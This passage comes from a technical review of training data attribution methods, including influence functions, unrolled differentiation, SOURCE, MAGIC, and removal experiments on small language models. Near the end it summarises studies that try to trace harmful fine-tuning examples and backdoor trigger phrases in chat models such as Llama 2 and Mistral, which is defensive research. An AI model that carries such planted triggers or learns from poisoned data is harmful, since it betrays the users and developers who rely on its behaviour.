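They also compared the average influence estimate with the average effect of retraining and found no correlation for the small network trained on the digits with varying initialization. The influence estimates did correlate with the effect of one more training step on the example. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that influence functions describe a local change to the model, while retraining changes it globally, which fits the distinction Bae and colleagues drew. They recommend trusting attribution scores only for pairs whose effect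 is consistent across runs, which were rare but appeared in most of the experiments.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues are less pessimistic. They argue that when training is noisy, even a good method can be expected to correlate poorly with leave-one-out retraining, because removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models. The noise in the ImageNet retraining test is an example of this problem. Results in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* fit their argument. All the attribution methods in that study scored much lower when retraining removed a single example than when it removed larger random subsets, although their ranking stayed mostly the same.

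### The distribution of trained models as the target

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose that attribution should predict how the distribution of trained models changes when an example is removed. An example's influence is then a measure of how much the distribution of some output, such as the loss on a test image, differs with and without that example in the training set. One such measure is the difference in means, which the linear datamodeling score already tests. Others are the difference in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

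These measures can pick out different examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues constructed a small regression problem in which removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, so it had the largest Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find training images whose removal would reduce the variance of an output, and the variance fell when they retrained without those images. The images that most affected the average were different. Someone who wanted more repeatable training would need a score for the effect on variance, which ordinary attribution does not provide.

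To estimate the new distribution without retraining, one can train several models on the full data and compute how each would have changed without the example. This would normally require differentiating through each run. By Mlodozeniec and colleagues' theorem, introduced earlier, the influence formula gives nearly the same result after long enough training, apart from a component along the flat directions. One can therefore take a sample of trained models and shift each by

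(1/N) H⁺ ∇L(z, θ*)

where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of that model's own Hessian. The shifted models approximate a sample from the distribution without z.

The theorem replaces convexity with other conditions:

- The learning rate must shrink over time, but slowly enough that training does not stall before it reaches a minimum.
- The gradients and curvature must be bounded and change smoothly, and the parameters and their sensitivity to the example's weight must stay bounded.
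- The run must settle at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some direction, the sensitivity would be expected to grow without limit.
- The example's gradient must have no component along the flat directions of the minimum, or its effect would keep accumulating there.
- All curvatures that are not exactly zero must stay above some fixed positive value.
- Training that starts near the minima must converge to them quickly enough.

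The condition on small curvatures is poorly suited to real networks, whose spectra are gapless. A direction with a curvature of one millionth satisfies the condition in principle, but training with a learning rate of 0.1 would need about ten million steps to get most of the way to the minimum along it. The theorem describes the limit of endless training and does not guarantee that a run of ordinary length gets close to that limit.

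A second argument by Mlodozeniec and colleagues considers the distribution of trained models rather than individual runs. It assumes that training produces parameters θ with probability proportional to exp(−β J(θ)), a Boltzmann distribution, so models with lower loss are more likely. When β is very large, nearly all the probability lies at the global minima. They proved that for a small enough change in the weight of an example z, shifting every model by its influence estimate brings the old distribution as close to the new one, by a standard measure of difference, as any smooth shift of this kind can. Like the first argument, this one does not require the loss to be convex, but it assumes that training finds global minima and that z has the same loss at all of them.

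They tested the first result on Concrete, a small regression dataset. The correlation between influence function predictions and predictions from differentiating through training rose to about 0.9 late in training, and it was higher at lower learning rates. The outputs they measured barely depended on the flat directions, so the component that influence functions miss made little difference. This supports the theorem for a small network trained for long enough, though it compares two estimates rather than checking either against retraining. In a separate test on Concrete, they removed a fixed subset of the data and retrained. The distribution predicted by differentiating through training was closer to the retrained models than the original distribution was.

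They also report that common attribution methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. This is weaker evidence, because the original distribution is already a good approximation when only one example is missing.

Unlike the PBRF, the distributional account justifies the influence formula with actual retraining as the target, but it requires training to have settled at a minimum. It also leads to the ordinary Hessian without damping rather than the damped Gauss-Newton formula. Its theorem does not apply to a large language model that stopped training before it converged, though the PBRF is still well motivated in that case.

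### Following an example through two steps

Unrolling differentiates through the steps of training to estimate how the final parameters would differ if an example had counted for less each time it appeared, with the initialization and data order unchanged. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points out that unrolling does not require the model to have converged.

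Suppose training consists of two steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the first on example z and the second on example w. Reducing the weight of z by ε gives

θ₁ = θ₀ − η(1 − ε) ∇L(z, θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − η ∇L(w, θ₁)

Differentiating the first line with respect to ε gives dθ₁/dε = η ∇L(z, θ₀), which is the immediate effect of z. The second step does not use z, but its gradient depends on θ₁, so it changes the effect that z has already had:

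dθ₂/dε = (I − ηH₁) · η ∇L(z, θ₀)

Here H₁ is the Hessian of the loss on w at θ₁. With a learning rate of 0.5, the second step halves the effect of z along a direction of curvature 1, keeps 99.5% of it along a direction of curvature 0.01, and increases it by 10% along a direction of curvature −0.2. Over 100 more steps with the same curvatures, the effect would almost vanish in the first direction, shrink to 61% of its size in the second, and grow to nearly 14,000 times its size in the third, where the curvature is negative.

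The effect of removing an example also depends on the order of the examples. With the loss ½(θ − x)² from the earlier four-number example, a starting value of θ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, training on 10 and then 2 takes θ to 5 and then 3.5. Skipping the step on the 10 would leave θ at 1, so removing the 10 changes the result by −2.5. Unrolling gives the same answer, because the immediate effect of the removal is 0.5 × (0 − 10) = −5 and the next step halves it. If the 2 comes first, θ goes to 1 and then 5.5, so removing the 10 changes the result by −4.5.

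In a longer run, each appearance of z adds an effect, and every later step multiplies it by its own I − ηH. If the curvature h and the gradient g of z stayed constant for K steps, the total for removing z would average

(1/N) · [1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ] / h · g

over random data orders. As K grows, the bracket approaches 1 for any positive curvature that is not too large for the learning rate, leaving g/(Nh). That is the influence formula. Unrolling and influence functions therefore agree when training runs for long enough under stable conditions and can differ when it does not.

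One can compute these products forwards or backwards. Going forwards, one updates dθ/dε alongside training, which needs little extra memory but covers only one removed example or group at a time. Going backwards from the gradient of a query's loss gives the effects of all training examples on that query in a single pass, but it needs the parameters from every step, and storing them all is impractical for large models. Before 2024, the largest model anyone had applied exact unrolling to had about 300,000 parameters, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*.

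### SOURCE: a few checkpoints instead of every step

That paper introduces SOURCE, which approximates unrolling with a handful of checkpoints. It divides training into segments, usually three, and treats the average gradient and the average curvature as constant within each one. It also treats the random variations at different steps as independent. Under these assumptions, the effect that an example acquires during a segment of K steps has a simple form. Along a direction of curvature h, SOURCE multiplies the example's average gradient by

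(1 − exp(−ηKh)) / h

This factor is about 1/h where the curvature h is high and about ηK where it is low, with η the learning rate and K the number of steps. For a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the factor is 1.0 at curvature 1 and 9.5 at curvature 0.01, whereas an undamped influence function would use 1 and 100. A later segment multiplies the effect by exp(−ηKh), using its own values of η, K and h, so later training erases the effect in directions of high curvature and largely preserves it in flat ones.

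The factor is close to 1/(h + λ), the multiplier in a damped influence function, with λ = 1/(ηK). In the example, λ = 0.1 gives 0.91 and 9.1. Damping is therefore similar to stopping early, and a larger λ corresponds to a shorter run or a lower learning rate. An influence function with this damping is approximately SOURCE with a single segment, except that it uses the final gradient and curvature instead of averages over the run.

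SOURCE uses EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. In most of the experiments it used six checkpoints, so it needed about six times as much compute as an influence function. A version that averages the parameters within each segment reduces this to about three times. For models trained with AdamW, a common optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps, part of the calculation does not fit the EK-FAC form, so the researchers used a cruder approximation for that part.

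The researchers compared SOURCE with influence functions and other methods on regression, image, text-classification and language-modelling tasks, using networks of up to 120 million parameters. When each method used a single trained model, SOURCE had the highest linear datamodeling score on every task. When they averaged each method's estimates over ten models, it still did so on every task except CIFAR-10. The score measures how well a method predicts the average result over several retrained models, so SOURCE's advantage is not limited to one run.

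SOURCE's advantage was larger where influence functions are less justified. In one test, the researchers corrupted 30% of the training labels or targets and trained for only three epochs. Influence functions then scored below TracIn, a method that adds up gradient dot products at several checkpoints and ignores curvature, although they had beaten it on networks closer to convergence. In another test, the researchers trained networks on one dataset and then on a second, and asked how the first had affected the final model. SOURCE can assign the first dataset to its own segment, which an influence function cannot do. In these settings, SOURCE applied to a single model usually outperformed the other methods averaged over ten models.

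Another experiment removed the training examples that each method ranked highest for a correctly classified test image, then retrained the model without them. Removing the examples that SOURCE chose caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by the other methods. This test is closer to how people use attribution than predicting the effect of random subsets, because it focuses on the highest-ranked examples.

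Some of SOURCE's improvement over influence functions may come from damping. The comparison used a damping value of only 0.00000001 for influence functions. The FashionMNIST network trained for about 1,900 steps at an effective learning rate of 0.3, which corresponds to a damping value of about 0.002 by SOURCE's formula. Using that value for influence functions might have closed part of the gap without extra checkpoints, but damping could not separate two stages of training.

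### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the exact derivative through training. They fix the initialization and the data order, so the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples. The target becomes how this specific model would have turned out with different data, and variation between seeds no longer limits the accuracy of the predictions. Averaging the predictions over several seeds would give the average effect.

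MAGIC starts from the gradient of a query's loss and works backwards through every training step, accounting for the optimizer's internal state. It saves only a small number of states from the run and recomputes the others as needed. This gives the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example. To predict the effect of removing a group, MAGIC adds up the predicted effects of removing each example, as influence functions do.

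MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights of the data changes this slope only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so researchers may have to modify them first. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was often enough to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, though MAGIC then cannot attribute anything to the data from those first steps.

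MAGIC was tested by removing random subsets of the training data and repeating the same run. It was compared with EK-FAC influence functions and TRAK, which applies a similar formula to compressed gradients. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for existing methods. It scored 0.97 for Gemma-2B, Google's language model, fine-tuned on instructions, while the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, while the other two methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because a linear approximation is less accurate for larger changes.

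### Errors that remain when a method follows the run

Unrolling can be inaccurate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined methods that approximate it for large models. They removed an example from the one batch in which it appeared, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the result with the methods' predictions. The errors came mainly from mismatches between the formula and the training procedure and from mathematical approximations. Errors introduced by the computer itself, such as rounding, contributed little.

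The main mismatch was that existing formulas assumed the optimizer was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), while developers usually train modern models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, which set the direction and size of each step. Removing an example therefore also changes how far the model moves at later steps, an effect the SGD formulas leave out. Deng and colleagues derived a version that tracks these averages. The table shows the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tested for each model.

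| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
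| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Correcting the optimizer helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered more. At a learning rate of 0.001, even the corrected formula had a correlation of only 0.09 for the convolutional network. Most of the remaining error came from estimating the change in the parameters, and Deng and colleagues attribute this error to the first-order approximation. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, which increases the approximation error at each step, and these errors accumulate over the rest of the run. Predictions were therefore much better for examples that appeared near the end of training. The efficient SGD formula that Deng and colleagues started from also approximates the curvature of each batch, so some of the error may come from that approximation rather than from linearization.

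They found the same trade-off when they used the scores to choose training data during a run. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's later effect but accumulates more error. For a perceptron on MNIST, the best results came from looking 5 steps ahead at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

Schioppa and colleagues found that small differences between runs can grow exponentially, which seems to conflict with MAGIC's near-perfect scores over whole runs. The smoothness requirement probably explains much of this discrepancy, because it excludes training in which a tiny change in the data produces a very different model. MAGIC's results show that a whole run can respond almost linearly to the removal of 1% of its data, but they don't show that ordinary training does.

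### What a fixed run reveals about influence functions

MAGIC shares two assumptions with influence functions: that an example's effect is proportional to its weight, and that effects add up. It still made accurate predictions when random subsets of 1% of the training data were removed in these settings, so most of the error in the EK-FAC estimates must come from other sources. Those estimates approximate the curvature, use only the final model, and do not account for the particular training run that the test repeats.

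Testing on a fixed run is somewhat unfair to influence functions, because a method that perfectly predicted the average effect over seeds would still miss whatever is specific to one run. As a rough estimate, if the run-specific part were as large as the variation Vary and colleagues found between seeds, a perfect predictor of the average would have a correlation of about 0.48 with single runs on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 for GPT-2. Those limits could be lower when only 1% of the data is missing, because the effect of the data is smaller. A method that scores 0.25 on a fixed run may therefore predict the average better.

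SOURCE outperformed influence functions that use the same EK-FAC approximation, and the researchers scored it against averages over seeds. Its advantage therefore comes from using information about training, including the damping this information implies, instead of relying on the final model alone, and not from a better curvature matrix or an easier target. The advantage was largest for unfinished and multi-stage training, where the non-convergence gap or the order of the data matters most. Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that better curvature would also help. No experiment covered here has separated all three sources of error in a large language model.

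### The cost of many queries

For a single query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom found that TRAK and EK-FAC were both 20 to 100 times slower than this. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass through training for every query, while the computation for the other two methods stays roughly constant. By these figures, MAGIC stops being faster somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. Attributing the 50 test texts in their GPT-2 experiment would take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs.

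The efficient formulas that Deng and colleagues studied avoid this by computing one vector for each appearance of a training example, which can then be compared with any query. In their basic form, however, they require maintaining a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, so for large models researchers have to compress the gradients, which adds another source of error. SOURCE can also reuse computation across queries, but it needs the training gradients at every checkpoint. With six checkpoints, a scan of 10 million sequences like the one by Grosse and colleagues would require 60 million gradients.

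All these methods also need records that the final model does not contain. SOURCE needs checkpoints and learning rates from throughout training, and MAGIC needs the exact data order and a way to reproduce every step. Developers can plan for this when they fine-tune a small model, as in the Gemma-2B experiment. For pretraining, the amount of computation is a more basic obstacle. At the same ratio, a single MAGIC query about a large language model's pretraining data would take three to five times as much computation as pretraining the model.

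## Tests that remove training data from language models

Removing one text from millions has too small an effect on a language model to measure reliably, so researchers can remove every text that has a known property. If the model then loses an ability, they know which texts the ability came from and can check whether influence scores point to the same ones. Two studies from late 2026 tested influence scores by retraining small language models without chosen groups of sentences. Other studies have judged the scores by different standards, and how well the scores perform depends heavily on whether researchers define relevant text as text that contains the answer or text that changes the model.

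### From a known property to a ranking

Sindlinger and colleagues split a training corpus into sentences with some property, such as a grammatical pattern, and sentences without it. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property. They kept the queries that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model got wrong, since those answers seem to depend on the removed sentences. They then computed influence scores for the full model and measured precision at ten, the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property.

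This test is easier than leave-one-out retraining because a score can pass it without predicting how much the loss would change. It is stricter than judging whether the top-ranked texts look relevant. A reader can find some connection between almost any two texts, and a text may rank highly because of a feature the reader didn't notice. In this test, the researchers decide what counts as relevant before they see the ranking, and comparison with the second model confirms that the removed text mattered.

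To isolate the property further, Sindlinger and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are correct, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by influence contrast, a training sentence's influence score for the correct sentence minus its score for the incorrect one. A training sentence about injured boys should score about equally on both, so its contrast should be near zero. A sentence that helps the model learn to match "himself" with "boy" should have a positive contrast.

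### Four grammatical patterns

The models had the GPT-2 architecture and were small by current standards, with about 125 or 356 million parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues trained them on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. The four patterns were:

- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", but not "There are all cars".
- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself".
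- Wh-islands: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"
- Negative polarity items, which are words that usually need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".

The table gives the results at 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns are the precision at ten for the three methods.

| Pattern | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered | Queries kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
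|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so the filtered models lost most or all of three patterns. They kept the pattern with "there", probably because the filter missed some examples (it caught 78% in a hand-checked sample). K-FAC had the highest precision on every pattern. In Sindlinger and colleagues' figures, TrackStar did worse than gradient similarity on wh-islands, although they call gradient similarity consistently the weakest method.

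The researchers also ran BM25, a keyword search formula similar to TF-IDF that does not use the model. Its precision was lower than the best influence method's on "there" and negative polarity, about the same on wh-islands, and 100% on reflexives. A word-matching method was almost certain to get a perfect score on reflexives, because the two sentences in a pair can differ only in the reflexive, and the researchers identified the relevant training sentences by searching for reflexives.

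K-FAC's 30% precision on reflexives is therefore hard to interpret. Many of the sentences without reflexives in its top ten had related structures. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also links a pronoun to the subject's gender, and might help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". Precision on reflexives was much higher for models trained on less text, and the share of these related sentences grew with the amount of training data. But when K-FAC found a sentence with a reflexive, the reflexive matched the one in the query 96% of the time, so the scores also tracked particular words.

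Precision was generally higher for queries whose answers depended on the removed text than for queries whose answers did not, which would be surprising if the scores only reflected surface similarity between sentences. However, the difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands.

In ordinary use, someone has only the model's output, not two sentences to contrast. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well as ranking by the contrast for "there" and wh-islands, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity.

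### Facts

To test factual knowledge, Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 relations between two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. They kept facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences, which left 601 facts for the 5.6-billion-token corpus and 3,221 for a model trained on Wikipedia. They removed the sentences that named both entities, and sentences that named only one if that entity was not too common.

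The removal reduced accuracy only slightly, from 18.8% to 15.1% on the first corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia. The filtered Wikipedia model got 261 facts wrong that the full model got right, but it also got 158 right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to reduced interference. For example, a model trained without sentences about Warsaw is less likely to name Warsaw instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Chance may also play a part, because they trained each model only once and the two models saw the data in different orders. Some of the 261 losses may therefore be unrelated to the removed sentences, in which case influence scores could not have identified a text responsible for them.

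Precision at ten was at most 35% on the first corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten named both entities and 66% named only one. These percentages are low but far above chance. If 100 of five million sentences named both entities, a random top ten would almost never include any of them.

A sentence that names only one entity can also be informative. A model that has often read "Paris" in French contexts may guess the right country without having read a sentence that states it. Sindlinger and colleagues counted these sentences as misses even though they had removed many of them before retraining, so the precision figures may understate how much relevant text the scores identified. However, some results were clearly artefacts. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as a city name and a date. The researchers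 attribute this to scaling every gradient to length 1, which gives a single mention in a short text more weight.

BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts when it used the contrast between a correct and an incorrect sentence. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the contrast raises the score of any sentence that mentions France. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked by the correct sentence alone.

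### Removing what the scores select

Sindlinger and colleagues trained both of their models on sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", so comparing the models cannot show whether such sentences contributed. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* by removing sentences with high influence scores. They used filters to identify direct examples of 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that the filter did not match, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained.

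The models had 67 million parameters and trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. Dai and colleagues computed influence with EK-FAC and set the damping to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, as Grosse and colleagues had done. They also divided each score by a measure of the size of the training sentence's gradient. They used one set of sentence pairs to choose the influential sentences and another to measure accuracy.

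Their comparison controlled for more than Sindlinger and colleagues' did. They repeated it for five models with different initializations, and each retrained model had the same initialization and data order as its original. They also retrained models after removing random sentences matched for length and word frequency, or the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. For five patterns with enough direct examples, they removed 60,000 randomly chosen direct examples. The table shows average accuracy for six of the patterns.

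| Pattern | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without influential sentences | Without BM25's choice | Without direct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this mouse") | 94.1% | 94.2% | 85.6% | 94.2% | – |
| Subject and verb, various plurals | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| Subject and verb across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
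| Superlative quantifiers ("at least") | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 74.3% | 71.3% |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | 82.4% | – |
| "It's herself who…" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 58.7% | – |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but by only 0.3 points on other patterns.

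This result is the strongest evidence so far that influence scores for a language model identify text that matters when the model is trained from scratch. The test is easier than predicting the effects of single examples, because selecting 60,000 sentences requires only a rough ranking. Dai and colleagues point out that the result does not show that the scores are the right size, and they interpret the scores as approximating the PBRF.

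The largest drops in accuracy need more cautious interpretation. A model that had lost a pattern might be expected to score near 50%, as if guessing, but an accuracy of 6.3% means that the model favors the ungrammatical sentence in about 94% of pairs. The largest drops generally came on patterns that the models had not learned well before the removal, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removing data may then only change which test wordings the model favors. The pairs used to choose the data for removal and the pairs used for testing also come from the same templates, which have a limited vocabulary.

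The comparison with direct examples is also uneven. The researchers removed the most influential indirect sentences but a random sample of direct ones, so the results don't show that indirect evidence is generally more important. Influence scores did tend to be higher for direct examples. For "there" with quantifiers, direct examples made up 90% of the 100 highest-scoring sentences but 1.2% of the corpus. Across the patterns, however, the median share of direct examples in the top 60,000 was 5.7%.

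The influential indirect sentences resembled the pattern more in structure than in vocabulary. For the 11 patterns where Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, these sentences met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Their word overlap with the test sentences was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of random sentences. The filter missed one influential sentence for reflexives, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", because it looked for a relative clause in the subject. Some of this "indirect" evidence is therefore a close variant of the pattern. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples the filter had missed.

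For two patterns, they also removed only the top 20,000 sentences. The extra drop was 5.4 points instead of 8.6 for determiners and nouns, and 1.9 instead of 3.2 for plural subjects and verbs. So removing a third of the sentences caused about 60% of the extra drop, as one would expect if the higher-ranked sentences mattered more.

These experiments took about 5,700 hours on H100 processors, nearly all of it to train the models. Computing the influence scores took 190 hours on less powerful processors. Researchers have done this kind of validation only on small models because it requires so much computation.

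### Text that states a fact and text that changes the answer

Researchers studying fact tracing had already found a difference between text that contains an answer and text that moves the model towards it. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, defined fact tracing as finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. To know which examples those were, they looked for facts that a pretrained model did not know and fine-tuned it on sentences that stated them.

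BM25 found these sentences more reliably than gradients or the model's internal activations did. Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the test favoured BM25 because the questions and training sentences often shared words, and because the model may already have partly known some of the facts. Fine-tuning on a partly known fact teaches the model little, so the gradients are small and a correct influence score would be low, an effect they called saturation. They also built a test from invented entities that the model could not have known, each with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The attribution methods were much more competitive with BM25 on this test.

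Later work confirmed that BM25 depends on shared wording. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's precision and recall fell sharply when the questions were paraphrased.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* and measured the two kinds of relevance separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and tested it on 5,415 facts. One measure was whether a method found text that states the fact, scored by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first such text. If the first such texts for three facts ranked 1, 2 and 10, the score would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53.

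The other measure was whether the text changed the model. They took one more training step on each of the top ten texts, starting from the finished model each time, and averaged the change in the probability of the right answer. They drew the top ten first from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then from the whole of C4. Gecko, in the table, is a separate model that compares texts by meaning.

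| Text chosen by | Rank score, Wikipedia | Change in probability | Rank score, C4 | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to state the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar chose had a larger effect on the model. Even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than TrackStar's passages. Many of TrackStar's passages supported a guess instead of stating the answer. For a question about a person's native language, one passage gave only the person's birthplace, Amsterdam, which makes Dutch likely. For a question about the runner Alemayehu Shumye, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. Other passages were irrelevant.

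The extra training step is a weaker test than removal. Its effect is roughly proportional to a gradient dot product, which favours methods like TrackStar. The step also measures what the finished model would learn from training on a text again, which can differ from what it learned the first time. A sentence that taught the model a fact early in training may have almost no effect later because of saturation. The results show that whether a text states a fact is a different property from how much it changes the model, but they don't show which texts the model needed to learn the fact.

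The two kinds of relevance became more similar as models improved, though they still differed in the largest model. TrackStar's rank score rose with both model size and amount of training, which suggests that better models rely more on text that states the fact.

Chang and colleagues also showed that the size of the search strongly affects performance. An earlier method, TRAK, had a rank score of 0.401 when it had to pick the right sentences from about 300 alternatives, but only 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million. Scaling the gradients to equal length was essential at this size, because otherwise long irrelevant passages with large gradients dominated the results. On C4, a version of TrackStar without this scaling or the curvature correction scored 0.003, and adding the scaling alone raised the score to 0.252.

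### Failures in fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. They tested three gradient methods: LiSSA, an approximation called DataInf that takes less compute, and a plain dot product of gradients. They also tested an alternative that compares the model's internal activations for the training text and the test text.

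One task mixed 20 harmful examples with benign ones and tested whether the top-ranked example for a harmful response was itself harmful. Another tested whether the top-ranked example belonged to the same class as the query, such as the same emotion or type of arithmetic problem. The table shows how often this was true for Llama 2.

| Method | Harmful, half the data | Harmful, 8% of the data | Emotion | Grammar | Arithmetic |
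|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0% | 0.1% | 26.7% | 14.0% | 98.0% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% | 27.2% | 15.0% | 98.0% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% | 33.2% | 39.0% | 99.0% |
| Similar activations | 97.5% | 97.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 100% |

A third task used backdoors, which are phrases that trigger harmful behaviour. The gradient methods identified examples with the right trigger about 70% to 80% of the time when there was one trigger, but did much worse with three or five. Comparing activations identified them nearly every time.

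For most of these tasks, Li and colleagues assumed that examples from the same class are the most influential, so a method that finds similar texts will do well whether or not those texts affected the model. The harmful examples are an exception, because the researchers also fine-tuned models on benign data alone. Those models almost never complied with harmful requests, while models trained on the mixture did so about 90% of the time, so the harmful examples clearly caused the behaviour. The gradient methods failed to find them.

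The 0.1% result is much worse than choosing at random, which would succeed 8% of the time, so something must have pushed benign examples to the top. A likely explanation is that a few benign examples had very large gradients, since the formulas Li and colleagues give do not scale the gradients to equal length. Chang and colleagues' results show how damaging that can be. On Mistral, the gradient methods succeeded 10% to 21% of the time, which is better than chance but still poor.

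Li and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that the curvature correction has almost no effect. They argue that the Hessian of a fine-tuned model has few curved directions, so its inverse after damping is nearly a constant multiple of the identity matrix. This fits the similar results for LiSSA and the plain dot product. But the argument holds only for the flat directions. Gradients tend to be large along the curved directions, so correcting them can still change a ranking considerably, even if there are few of them.

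The second proposed cause is that it is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. The gradient methods' accuracy fluctuated during training, while the accuracy of activation similarity stayed high.

The third objection is that changes in parameters do not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on benign data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. Distance is therefore a poor guide to behaviour, but influence functions do not predict behaviour from distance alone. They multiply the parameter shift by the query's gradient, so two shifts of equal length can have very different predicted effects. The objection would be stronger if the predicted change in the query's loss had differed from the actual change, but Li and colleagues did not measure this.

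They also suggest that earlier successes on language models came from the cases researchers chose. Dai and colleagues' later results are hard to explain that way, because the scores selected text that mattered for all 15 patterns. But the two studies differ in almost every other respect, including model size, kind of training and scaling of the scores. Both can be right if influence functions work for grammar in small pretrained models and unscaled scores fail in LoRA fine-tuning.

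### Benchmarks based on applications

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. The benchmark includes EK-FAC, several other gradient methods, and baselines such as BM25 and activation similarity. No method did best on every task, and the baselines sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods. For some tasks, using a language model to classify each text was enough.

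Jiao and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts that had affected earlier tests. For fact tracing, they paraphrased text so that a method could not succeed by matching words. For toxicity, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 benign conversations and confirmed that the unsafe ones made the trained models behave worse. They then made a harder version by adding examples in which the assistant refuses a toxic request. These resemble the unsafe examples in style but teach the opposite behaviour. Attribution methods performed substantially worse on this version, so part of their success on the easier one probably came from recognizing toxic requests rather than unsafe responses.

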